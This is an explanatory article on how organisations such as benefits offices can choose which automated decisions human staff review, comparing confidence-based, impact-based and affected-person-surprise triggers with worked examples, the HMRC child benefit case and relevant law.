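# Using the affected person's surprise to decide which AI decisions a human reviews

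## Which automated decisions a person checks

Benefits offices, banks, hospitals and employers use software to make decisions about people, and have staff check some of them. Staff rarely have time to check every decision, so the organisation needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. The usual rules select the least certain decisions, or the kinds of decision that can do the most damage. Another possible rule is to select the decisions that the person affected would not expect.

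In a hypothetical case, a woman receives a monthly benefit for herself and two children. In March, the benefit office's software compares her record with a payroll file, finds a full-time job under her name, and stops the payment. The software estimates a 98% probability that this decision is right, but the job belongs to someone else with the same name and date of birth. The woman knows that her work, rent and household haven't changed since February, but nobody at the office does. If the office checks only decisions with low probabilities, nobody will look at hers until she complains. If it checks stopped payments first, someone may look at hers before then, depending on how many other payments stopped that month.

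That woman is imaginary, but thousands of people in the UK were in a similar position in 2025. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, had begun checking claimants against Home Office travel records to find those who had moved abroad. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from Heathrow and back. Two years later, HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his payment. Other families had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* explains that the Irish land border has no routine passport checks to record such a return. Some people had never left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child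 benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC suspended payment as soon as it opened each enquiry. It confirmed about 38% of the cases as ineligible, while about 59% either proved eligible or dropped out once staff looked at UK payroll records. The parallel with the imaginary woman is incomplete, because the National Audit Office describes a data match followed by staff enquiries, not a model that scores its own confidence. The comparison is still relevant here because the claimants knew where they lived.

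### Triggers and the review budget

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both systems that follow fixed rules and those that use machine learning. This broad definition is useful because a simple record match can stop a payment just as a neural network can. UK law has a narrower category of "solely automated" decisions, which must involve "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" (quoted in *Unequal Uncertainty*, 2025).

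The affected person is the one the decision is about, such as a benefit claimant, patient, borrower or cardholder, not the official who operates the system. A reviewer is a staff member who examines a single decision and has the authority to change it. Reviewers also make mistakes, and they often defer to the system. The trigger is the rule for which automated decisions go to a reviewer. The review budget is the number of decisions that reviewers can check properly in a given period.

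HMRC found it hard to meet the "properly" part of that last definition. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs of a UK job before they contacted anybody, and this check alone removed 12% of the matches. Those staff were not available in time for the 2025 rollout. HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. When HMRC started again in March 2026, it put the check back at the front and capped new cases at 50 a week, later 100, to keep the number of decisions within its budget. An organisation that cannot limit its decisions in this way has to choose which ones its reviewers check.

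The method of choosing decisions for review can greatly affect how many harmed people reviewers find. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks hiring decisions by an estimate of how strongly bias affected each one. Reviewing the top 5% of the ranking found 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing 5% at random found 6%. The test favoured the ranking, because the ranking measures the same kind of harm that the test counts. Benefits offices have no such score for wrong decisions in general, and the debate over what should trigger a review is largely about what they could use instead.

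When there are too few reviewers to check every decision, one of three triggers could select the cases they see. A confidence-based trigger selects decisions that the system gives a low probability of being right. An impact-based trigger selects the decisions, or kinds of decision, in which a mistake would do the most harm. An expectation-based trigger selects decisions that the affected person did not expect or would not expect. The woman's stopped payment is a confident error, meaning a wrong decision that the system gave a high probability of being right, so a confidence-based trigger will miss it however well the office runs it.

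### Whose surprise

In an expectation-based trigger, surprise means that the affected person gave the actual outcome a low probability. Surprise comes in degrees. There are formulas for it, but the idea does not depend on them. Confusingly, people also use the word for two other things.

One kind of surprise is the model's, when an input is unlike its training data, such as a claim from a household with seven foster children and a pension from abroad. The other is the institution's, when a total is unusual. For example, staff at an office that normally stops 300 payments a month will want to know why it stopped 900 in March.

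A person's surprise, an unusual record and a jump in the monthly total can easily occur separately. The woman with the namesake is surprised when her payment stops, but the model classes her record as ordinary, and one more stopped payment barely changes the monthly total. The foster household may be very different from those in the training data and still receive exactly the amount it expected. If parliament abolishes a supplement, the total of reduced payments rises sharply, even though most claimants heard about the change a year earlier.

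HMRC's rollout shows how an institution can miss a serious problem if it watches only its totals. The pilot used travel data covering absences in the previous 12 months, but in the rollout the Home Office's matching went back five years, which nobody at HMRC had planned. The share of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice the change at first. Calls from claimants rose during October, and at the end of the month HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. By February it had handled over 22,500 calls. Calls are a crude measure of surprise, since a claimant might ring because the letter surprised her or because the form enclosed with it was 14 pages long. Even so, the rise in calls was a sign of a problem that the match rate did not show.

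Research on human oversight has paid more attention to the other two kinds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of cues that should alert an overseer, including confidence estimates, signs of a mismatch between training and use, and an unexpected overall distribution of outputs. The examples are only illustrative, but they do not include the affected person's expectation. The paper also describes a hypothetical hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order the retraining of a model, but those reports lead to a repair of the system rather than a review of one patient's result.

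### What it means to expect something

Claimants have expectations about what a benefits office owes them and about what it will do, and the two can conflict. In the same way, a mother can expect her son home by ten because he owes her that, and also expect, from long experience, that he will be late.

Strictly defined, the expectation-based trigger depends on what the affected person predicted the office would decide. A man whom the office has wrongly refused three times may be certain that he qualifies but equally certain that it will refuse him again. When it does, he has a grievance but is not surprised, so the trigger would not send his case to a reviewer. It would send the case of a woman who receives $400 more than usual for no reason she can think of, although she has no grievance, at least until the office asks for the money back. The trigger would treat the two cases differently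 even if the office had got both wrong.

Counting a belief about entitlement as well could avoid that uncomfortable result, but the trigger would then pick up nearly everyone who disagrees with a decision, including people who have misread the rules, and would begin to resemble an ordinary appeal. In practice, the wording of the question determines which belief the office records. People would answer "How likely did you think this outcome was before you opened the letter?" with a forecast and "Do you think this decision is right?" with a view about entitlement. They could answer "Did you expect this?" with either, and the office would not know which.

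Disappointment also differs from surprise. It means disliking the outcome, however likely it was. A father whose youngest child turns 20 may be sorry to lose the benefit, but he has known the date for years. The unexplained $400 is surprising but welcome. A trigger based on disappointment would send reviewers many correct refusals and no overpayments.

### Before and after the decision takes effect

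An office can use confidence-based and impact-based triggers before a decision takes effect, because it has all the information these triggers require as soon as the software produces its output. The EDPS considers this the stage when oversight can have the greatest consequences, since an operator can still prevent the harm.

Reported surprise is surprise that the affected person states, for example in a reply, a dispute or an appeal, so it is available only after she has heard the decision. The law already gives her ways to respond at that point. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes the right to ask for a human after a solely automated decision as one of the most common legal safeguards, and *Unequal Uncertainty* lists similar rights in the UK, including a right to contest the decision. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt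 and colleagues, summarises a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who lists monitoring at an affected person's request alongside monitoring that the law always requires. A person can make such a request without being surprised, as the man with three refusals could.

People can be told of a decision before it takes effect. In HMRC's first rollout, HMRC stopped the payment and sent the letter at about the same time, so a claimant's protest could only repair the damage. In the second rollout, HMRC gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments. With a notice period like that, a reviewer can learn of a claimant's surprise before the decision takes effect.

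Predicted surprise is an estimate, made before the office issues a decision, of how unexpected the decision will be to the affected person. The office doesn't have to wait for a reply, so this method could protect people who never write back. But the office has to infer a person's expectations from her records, and a faulty record was the original problem.

### How far the expectation-based trigger exists

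A short search of research papers and the web found no proposal for the expectation-based trigger under that name or a similar one, and no organisation that describes its routing in those terms. A longer search might find either. The parts of the trigger exist separately in several fields.

The idea that surprise makes people want a closer look comes from research on explainable AI, which studies how to make a system's outputs understandable to people. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) treats surprise and violated expectations as the usual triggers for needing an explanation. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) similarly argues that when non-expert users who generally trust a system ask why it did something, they probably expected something else. In the user study behind *EUCA* (2021), participants were less motivated to check the explanation when a prediction matched their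 expectations, and some looked only at the prediction. These papers are about when to explain an output, and they do not establish that surprising outputs are wrong more often.

The nearest thing to a working version is the "delta check" in medical laboratories, which compares a patient's new result with the same patient's previous one and holds the new result back if the gap is too large. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a check into a system at a Beijing hospital, described in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*. It looks back up to 60 days and sets its limit by how much a hormone normally varies within one person and how much the measurement itself varies. In the final version, 77.8% of specimens passed without manual review, and the delta check accounted for 26% of the rejections, or roughly one specimen in 17. The check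 cannot be used for new patients, who have no earlier result. According to *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, a large gap may come from a real change in the patient's condition or from a problem with the sample, such as a mix-up between two patients. Similarly, a sudden change in a benefit payment may come from a real change in the person's circumstances or from an error. But the delta check compares a result with an earlier record rather than with what the patient expects, so it may hold back a result that she fully expected because she started taking thyroid hormone last month.

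Water and energy companies do something similar with bills. The software manual *Exception Report* describes a list of customers whose usage is outside their normal range, which staff review before billing. In the City of Billings' *Utility Billing Sept 30 Presentation Slides*, the process starts when a customer is worried about a bill. Staff compare the usage with previous years and review the bill in depth only if the usage is out of line. This is very close to an expectation-based trigger, with the customer's history as a test of the complaint. Oracle's *Business Customer Engagement High Bill Alert AMI FAQs* describes a different use of predicted surprise. The software warns customers, not reviewers, when it projects their energy use and costs to be at least 30% above the same period last year.

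Chicago's experience with water bills is a reason for caution about all such lists. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the City’s Metered Water Billing* (2026) examined billing spikes, meaning bills for at least twice the customer's previous use, and concluded that the city's reports did not reliably identify billing errors. More than 20 customers had complained on local television that their bills spiked without any increase in use. Some spikes came from the city's own mistakes, but a leak the customer hasn't noticed can also produce a surprising bill that is correct.

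### Ten thousand decisions and 500 reviews

An invented batch of decisions puts the three triggers on the same footing. A benefits office makes 10,000 automated decisions, of which 400 are wrong, and its review budget is 500. The wrong decisions differ in what they cost the affected person:

| Wrong decisions | Number | Cost to each person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a payment | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
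| Other errors | 300 | $100 | $30,000 |
| All | 400 | | $130,000 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that a reviewer recognises every wrong decision she sees. If the office picks its 500 reviews at random, it checks 5% of the batch and on average finds 5% of the errors, which is 20. About five of those will be stopped payments and 15 will be smaller errors, worth $6,500 together. The yield, the share of reviewed decisions that turn out to be wrong, is 4%. A random audit also shows how many errors the triggers miss, but for finding errors it is the baseline that any trigger has to beat. A perfect trigger would find all 400 errors in 400 reviews, leaving 100 unused.

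An office can combine the three triggers, either by giving each a share of the 500 or by writing a single rule with several conditions. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) sets out a rule with several conditions. Its conditions for letting a system act alone include high enough confidence, low enough risk and information with sufficient authority behind it. An office could add a limit on predicted surprise.

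## The case for checking decisions the system is unsure of

A benefits office that makes 10,000 decisions and can review 500 can often rank them by the probability the software gives to its own answer. The software computes this probability while making the decision, so it takes almost no extra computation. The office has it before any letter goes out, even for a claimant who never opens her post. Staff can test it by deciding a sample of cases again and counting how often the software was right at each level of confidence. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* says that a model's confidence is correlated with its performance, so it makes sense to ask a person about a photo when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat. An expectation-based trigger needs a reply from the claimant, or a second model, before it can rank decisions.

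### Chow's rule

Suppose a decision has probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong decision costs *L*, and a review costs *c*. If the office lets the decision stand, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If a reviewer checks it and always corrects an error, the cost is *c*. So the office should review when

*p* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *L*.

This is Chow's rule, after Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer.

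In the invented batch, the 400 wrong decisions cost $130,000, or $325 each on average. If a review costs $20, a decision is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 20 / 325, or about 6.2%. A decision with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of $32.50, so it is worth reviewing. The decision to stop the payment of the woman with a namesake has a 2% chance of being wrong and an expected cost of $6.50, so it is not. But a wrongly stopped payment costs $1,000, and using that figure instead of the average raises her expected cost to $20, exactly the cost of a review. This is the argument for weighting by harm. A decision picked at random has a 4% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it saves $13 on average and costs $20. Random audits therefore lose money by this calculation, though an office may have good reasons to run them.

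If more than 500 decisions exceed the threshold, the office has to choose among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule still applies. An office could put a price on each review, set a maximum error rate and review as little as possible, or fix the number of reviews and minimise the errors that remain. In all three versions it should review cases in order of expected loss, highest first, and only the stopping point differs. If all errors are equally serious, it should start with the least confident decisions.

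Reviewers make mistakes too. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the reviewer's expected errors to the cost of a review. If reviewers decide each case afresh and get 5% of them wrong, the threshold for review in the batch rises from 6.2% to 11.2%. The software is wrong 4% of the time, so these reviewers would do slightly worse on an average case. They help only on cases where the software is much less reliable than usual, and a good confidence score finds those cases.

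### Calibration

Chow's rule requires the real probability of error, but the software supplies only an estimate. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of 1,000 decisions that a calibrated system makes with 98% confidence, about 980 should be correct. The woman's stopped payment is compatible with this, since it could be one of the other 20. If the system is overconfident, so that its 98% decisions are right only 90% of the time, the office will skip reviews that Chow's rule would require given the real probability of error.

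A model small enough to run on a laptop can be well calibrated. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained such a model to read reports of randomised trials and judge whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or did neither. Li registered the success criteria before testing the model on 1,218 questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 1.7 percentage points. In the most confident band, which held 966 answers, average confidence was 98.4% and 97.4% of the answers were right. The scores therefore implied that 1.6% of these answers would be wrong, but 2.6% were.

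### What the least confident cases contain

A risk-coverage curve shows what an office gets for its reviews. Coverage is the share of decisions that nobody checks, and risk is the error rate among them. As reviewers take more of the least confident decisions, coverage falls, and risk should fall with it. Three points from Li's curve:

| Answers left unchecked | Number | Errors among them | Error rate |
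|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
| Most confident 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| Most confident 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

Someone who checked the 243 least confident answers would find 64 of the 89 errors, a yield of 26%. Checking 243 answers at random would find about 18. This is a strong benchmark for the other triggers, but it still misses 25 errors, more than a quarter of the total. The benefits office is also worse off than Li's reader, because it can check only 5% of its decisions. And Li measured the model's calibration only on the kind of article it was trained to read.

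Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review, a difference an office would miss if it compared products only on accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence, and an oversight rule decided which verdicts went to a clinician. On its own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 audits. Sonnet 5 probably needed fewer reviews because its confidence separated its right and wrong verdicts better.

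### Learning to defer

A low score shows that the software is unreliable on a case, but the reviewer may be no better. Suppose the software has a 70% chance of being right about a complicated foster-care claim and a reviewer has a 65% chance. On a simpler claim, their chances are 90% and 99%. A confidence-based trigger sends the reviewer the foster-care claim, which the reviewer is more likely than the software to get wrong. A family of methods called learning to defer would send the simpler claim instead, because they route each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces these methods to papers from 2018 and 2020 that trained the predictor and the routing rule together.

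Li tested handing over uncertain cases, but to a larger AI model (Gemma 4 31B) rather than to a person. Passing on the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%, too small a change for Li to claim an improvement. Passing on half of the answers lowered it to 87.7%. The larger model had not been trained on the task. It was right on only 37 of the questions that the smaller model got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the smaller model got right.

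To route cases this way, an office needs to know how reliable its reviewers are, which changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most earlier methods assume that reliability is fixed, although people get tired. Their system predicts each expert's next results from their recent ones, and outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

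Reviewing only low-confidence decisions also limits feedback. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a system that learns how accurate it is only from the cases it passes to people. Similarly, a benefits office that reviews only low-confidence decisions gets no corrections for high-confidence ones unless it also runs random audits or listens to complaints.

### Confident errors

Software can give a wrong answer a high probability for at least three reasons, one of which is incorrect input data. The woman's payroll match looks like thousands of others that did mean a new job, so the software gives it the same high probability.

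Another is a wrong rule that the software applies correctly. Suppose the law ends a benefit when a child turns 20, but a programmer has typed 18. The software will stop the payment for every 18-year-old without flagging any of the cases as uncertain. Similarly, if caseworkers misread the law for years, a machine-learning model trained on their decisions will repeat the mistake, and it will look well calibrated as long as the office tests it against those decisions.

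The third reason is that the case is unlike the training data. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the model may ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

Systems that follow fixed rules often have no confidence score, so an office can't use confidence to choose which of their decisions to review. HMRC's comparison with travel records, for example, either found a return journey or didn't. An office could construct a score, such as one based on how closely two names match, but only for the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of.

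*Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) recounts how faulty accounting software, which the UK Post Office introduced in 2000, began to show money missing at some branches. The Post Office assumed that the people running those branches had stolen it, and more than 700 cases ended in prosecution. Knowles and colleagues argue that an organisation that expects dishonesty will take such findings as proof that its system works. The figures therefore gave the Post Office no warning and did not surprise it, but the people accused knew that they had not taken the money.

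### The search for unknown unknowns

Researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns", and errors made with low confidence "known unknowns". Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost made an early attempt to find unknown unknowns in *Beat the Machine* (2011). They observed that people usually label the cases a model is least certain about, which are exactly the wrong ones to check for confident errors. Instead, they paid online workers to find web pages that would fool two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. The bonus, up to 50 cents a page, rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

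For hate speech, the classifier had misjudged 27% of the pages the workers submitted, against 9% in a sample spread evenly over the confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. An office shouldn't expect to find errors at such high rates in its own files, because the workers could look for tricky pages anywhere on the web. Attenberg and colleagues explain that the firm had to pay people to look because usually nobody finds out when a classifier passes a hateful page as harmless, whereas a cardholder will eventually report a fraud on her account. A wrongly stopped benefit is more like the card fraud, since somebody notices it.

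Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search. They took predictions with more than 65% confidence, grouped similar ones together, and had an algorithm choose which group to sample next, favoring groups where it had already found errors. A person then gave the true answer for each sampled case. When the person could check only a fifth of these predictions, the method did better on cat and dog pictures than sampling at random or taking the least confident ones first. But it depends on errors clustering and on something in the data marking the cluster. White dogs meet that condition, and so might the forms that one faulty scanner misread. If nothing in the woman's record sets her apart from people who really did start a job, the search can do no better than chance.

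A later paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, combines the two methods by deriving simple rules that describe when a model is confident, then challenging workers to find exceptions. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) looked at models that predict which students will pass a course. In courses that mixed online and classroom teaching, one type of neural network made more confident errors than uncertain ones, while another type of model with similar accuracy showed the opposite pattern. An office could run the same comparison before buying a system. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) retrained language models on artificial examples aimed at their weak points, which reduced the number of highly confident mistakes.

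*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) may offer the most practical idea for a benefits office, which is to test outputs against common sense. For example, a car in a video shouldn't vanish for one frame and then come back. Such checks found errors among detections at the 94th percentile of confidence, which a search for uncertain cases would miss. Like the delta check in hospital laboratories, they compare a result with something other than the model's own score.

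### Gaps between groups

Even if reviewing uncertain cases lowers the overall error rate, some groups may benefit much less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. In one test, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it answered only the half of the questions it was more confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. In a test on hair colour in photos, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the model answered fewer questions, because its most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

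The X-ray test suggests how this happens. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube, including those nobody has diagnosed yet. The model's confidence can't reveal the problem because it depends on the same shortcut. Jones and colleagues found that the gaps shrank considerably when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate for every group. This training requires data on which group each person belongs to, which an office may not have.

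*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) accepts that one shared threshold can widen the gaps between groups, and proposes a classifier that is fair and accurate because it declines to decide some cases. Those cases go to reviewers, so making the classifier fair uses some of the available human review.

*Unequal Uncertainty* describes a different harm. Lenders often have sparse or incomplete records for applicants from under-represented groups, so a model is more often unsure about them. Under a confidence-based trigger, these applicants wait longer and depend more on an individual loan officer's judgment. The paper argues that withholding uncertain predictions from staff risks unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. It proposes instead showing staff every prediction, with a yellow warning flag on the uncertain ones, though it leaves open whether this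 leads to better decisions. The same group can suffer both harms, with more of its members waiting for a reviewer and more of the model's confident errors about the group going unreviewed.

### Better scores

Defenders of confidence-based review can reply that these are faults of poor scores, and that scores can improve. But better calibration helps less than one might expect when an office can review only a fixed number of decisions. If the office corrects every 99% to 95% and every 95% to 90%, the same 500 decisions are still at the bottom of the list. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) showed that such rescaling rarely changes the order of cases, and that real gains come from scores that reorder them. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) found the same with software that traces blood vessels in images of the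 eye. Handing over the least certain 25% of pixels cut the error rate in the rest by about 80%, but a standard recalibration did not improve on that.

Calibration is more useful when the office does it separately for each kind of outcome. Singh and colleagues studied a method designed to include the right answer in a short list 90% of the time. On 15 datasets, including credit and card fraud, the method could meet that target overall while including the right answer for less than 1% of rare cases, such as frauds. Setting a separate standard for each class raised that share by 62 percentage points on average. An office that rarely stops payments could check the calibration of its stopped payments separately.

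Another remedy is to have several models, called an ensemble, answer the same question and to treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. Rabanser and Papernot count ensembles among the methods that do improve the order. But models tend to make the same mistakes, and according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the overlap is larger among the more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

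That result weakens the case for voting more than the case for using disagreement to trigger review. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the best model was contradicted by another on most of the questions it got wrong. But reviewing every case where a single model disagrees would probably flag far too many cases for a small review budget. And if all 15 models read the same false payroll record, the error would not make them disagree.

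A third remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases that are ambiguous from cases that are new to the model, and a system can decline to answer either. A detector of new cases might catch the household with seven foster children and a pension from abroad, but it can miss errors. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' test, picking the pictures least like the training data found fewer confident errors than their own search did. Ordinary uncertainty scores sometimes still work well on new data. When Maganti tried the eye software on images from two other collections, it traced vessels less accurately, but its uncertainty was still a fairly good guide to the errors. Neither method would help the woman with the namesake, because a record of a full-time job is ordinary. To find that error, the office would need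 information from outside the record, which it could get by calling her or the employer.

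## The case for checking decisions that matter most

A benefits office that reviews every stopped payment will check the payment of the woman who shares her name with someone else, even though the software gave its decision a 98% probability of being right. The rule works whether the software's confidence scores are accurate, inaccurate or missing, because the office only has to know that the decision stops a payment and that a stopped payment can do serious harm.

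The argument for an impact-based trigger is that review is meant to prevent harm. A reviewer who corrects ten underpayments of $5 has found more errors than one who corrects a single stopped payment, but has done much less for claimants. Stakes are also easier to write into law than the AI's confidence. A parliament can require a person to decide every refusal, and a court or an auditor can check whether the office complied. A law requiring review of decisions with less than 90% confidence would be much harder to enforce, because a supplier could change the scores with a software update.

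### How harm moves the threshold

In the invented batch, a review costs $20 and a wrongly stopped payment costs $1,000, so under Chow's rule the threshold for reviewing a stopped payment is 20 / 1,000, or 2%. For an error that costs $100, it is 20 / 100, or 20%. The 6.2% threshold, based on the average cost, was too high for stopped payments and too low for everything else.

These thresholds can reverse the order in which an office reviews its cases. A stopped payment with a 3% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of $30, while a small adjustment with a 25% chance has an expected cost of $25. The office should check the stopped payment first, but a confidence-based trigger would put the adjustment far ahead of it.

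Wrongly stopped payments do $100,000 of harm in the batch. How much of it the office can prevent with 500 reviews depends on how many payments it stopped in total. If it picks its reviews at random from the stopped payments, the averages are:

| Payments stopped | Share that are wrong | Wrong stops found | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 100 | $100,000 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 25 | $25,000 |
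| 5,000 | 2% | 10 | $10,000 |

Even in the last row, with 5,000 stopped payments, an impact-based trigger prevents more harm than choosing cases at random from the whole batch, which prevents $6,500. But the 500 reviews cost $10,000, so the office only breaks even. The trigger is therefore most useful when the serious outcome is rare.

The hardest part is putting a figure on harm. The $1,000 in the example is invented, and a real office would have to decide whether to count late fees on the rent, a high-interest loan or weeks of worry. Money is also a poor way to compare harm between people, since losing $200 may be worse for someone with no savings than losing $1,000 is for someone with plenty. Many rules use rough classes of harm to avoid these calculations.

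### A system, an outcome or a single case

An organisation can apply an impact-based trigger to a whole system, to one kind of outcome or to a single case.

If the trigger for human review applies to a whole system, the damage the system could do is assessed once, before launch, and a person must then review all of its decisions or none of them. This is a sensible way to decide whether to automate something at all, but it does not help an office choose which 500 of one system's 10,000 decisions to review.

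A rule that selects one kind of outcome for review, such as every refusal or every stopped payment, does divide up the batch. But it usually selects outcomes that are bad for the claimant, so it misses mistakes in the claimant's favour, like the unexplained extra $400.

A rule for single cases uses facts such as the number of children and other income to estimate what each person stands to lose. This should be the most precise version, but it relies on the same records as the decision. The woman's record wrongly shows a full-time salary, so software using it would rate her as able to manage without the benefit and move her down the list because of the error that a reviewer needed to find. The cruder rule about all stopped payments does not have this weakness.

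### Impact in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known legal threshold based on impact. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person usually has the right to ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

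In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' early compromise text appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that the European Parliament still had to settle its own. The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

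The UK has already moved further from a prohibition. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with articles that still single out "significant" decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects. But the general restriction now covers only significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation may rely on software alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision's impact therefore determines whether the affected person has the right to human review, but they still have to request it.

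In Canada, impact determines whether a federal system needs a person at all. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels, and a department must assess its system before putting it into use. The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025. Under the earlier text, the levels worked like this:

| Level | Impact | Typical duration | Who could make the final decision |
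|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person |

The directive also required approval from more senior officials at higher impact levels, with the department's deputy head approving level III systems and the Treasury Board approving level IV systems. Above the lowest levels, it required an individual explanation for anyone who was refused a benefit or service.

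Reversibility is a reasonable test of harm, but it can be misleading for benefit payments. An office can reverse a stopped payment by sending the money later, which might suggest level II and no human decision, but the family may have lost its flat by then.

Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has barred health plans from using software to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision. Insurers may still automate approvals, which makes sense if the main fear is that patients will go without treatment. The law makes no allowance for a limited review budget, so an insurer that refuses more care needs more clinicians.

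### Risk, repair and impact

Finding an error helps the affected person only if the reviewer can put it right. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a score that takes this into account:

review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost of review

Risk is the estimated chance that an answer is wrong. Repairability, a number from 0 to 1, combines how clearly the evidence shows what needs fixing with how obvious the correction is. If repairability and cost are the same for every case, ranking by this score gives the same order as ranking by expected loss.

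They tested the score on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were correct, and the researchers had introduced errors of five types into the other 360. They set the weights for each type by hand and gave every review the same cost:

| Type of error | Repairability | Impact | Repairability × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
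| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |

With a budget of 20%, or 144 reviews, ranking by risk alone missed 60.5% of the errors and ranking by review value missed 60.0%. There were 360 errors, so even a perfect ranking would have missed 216 of them, or 60.0%. The two results had little room to differ because almost all the answers each ranking selected for review were wrong.

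Ranking by risk and ranking by review value produced different sets of wrong answers for review. Reviewers could have repaired about 43 errors using the risk ranking, leaving 88.1% of all errors unrepaired, and about 102 using the review-value ranking, leaving 71.6%.

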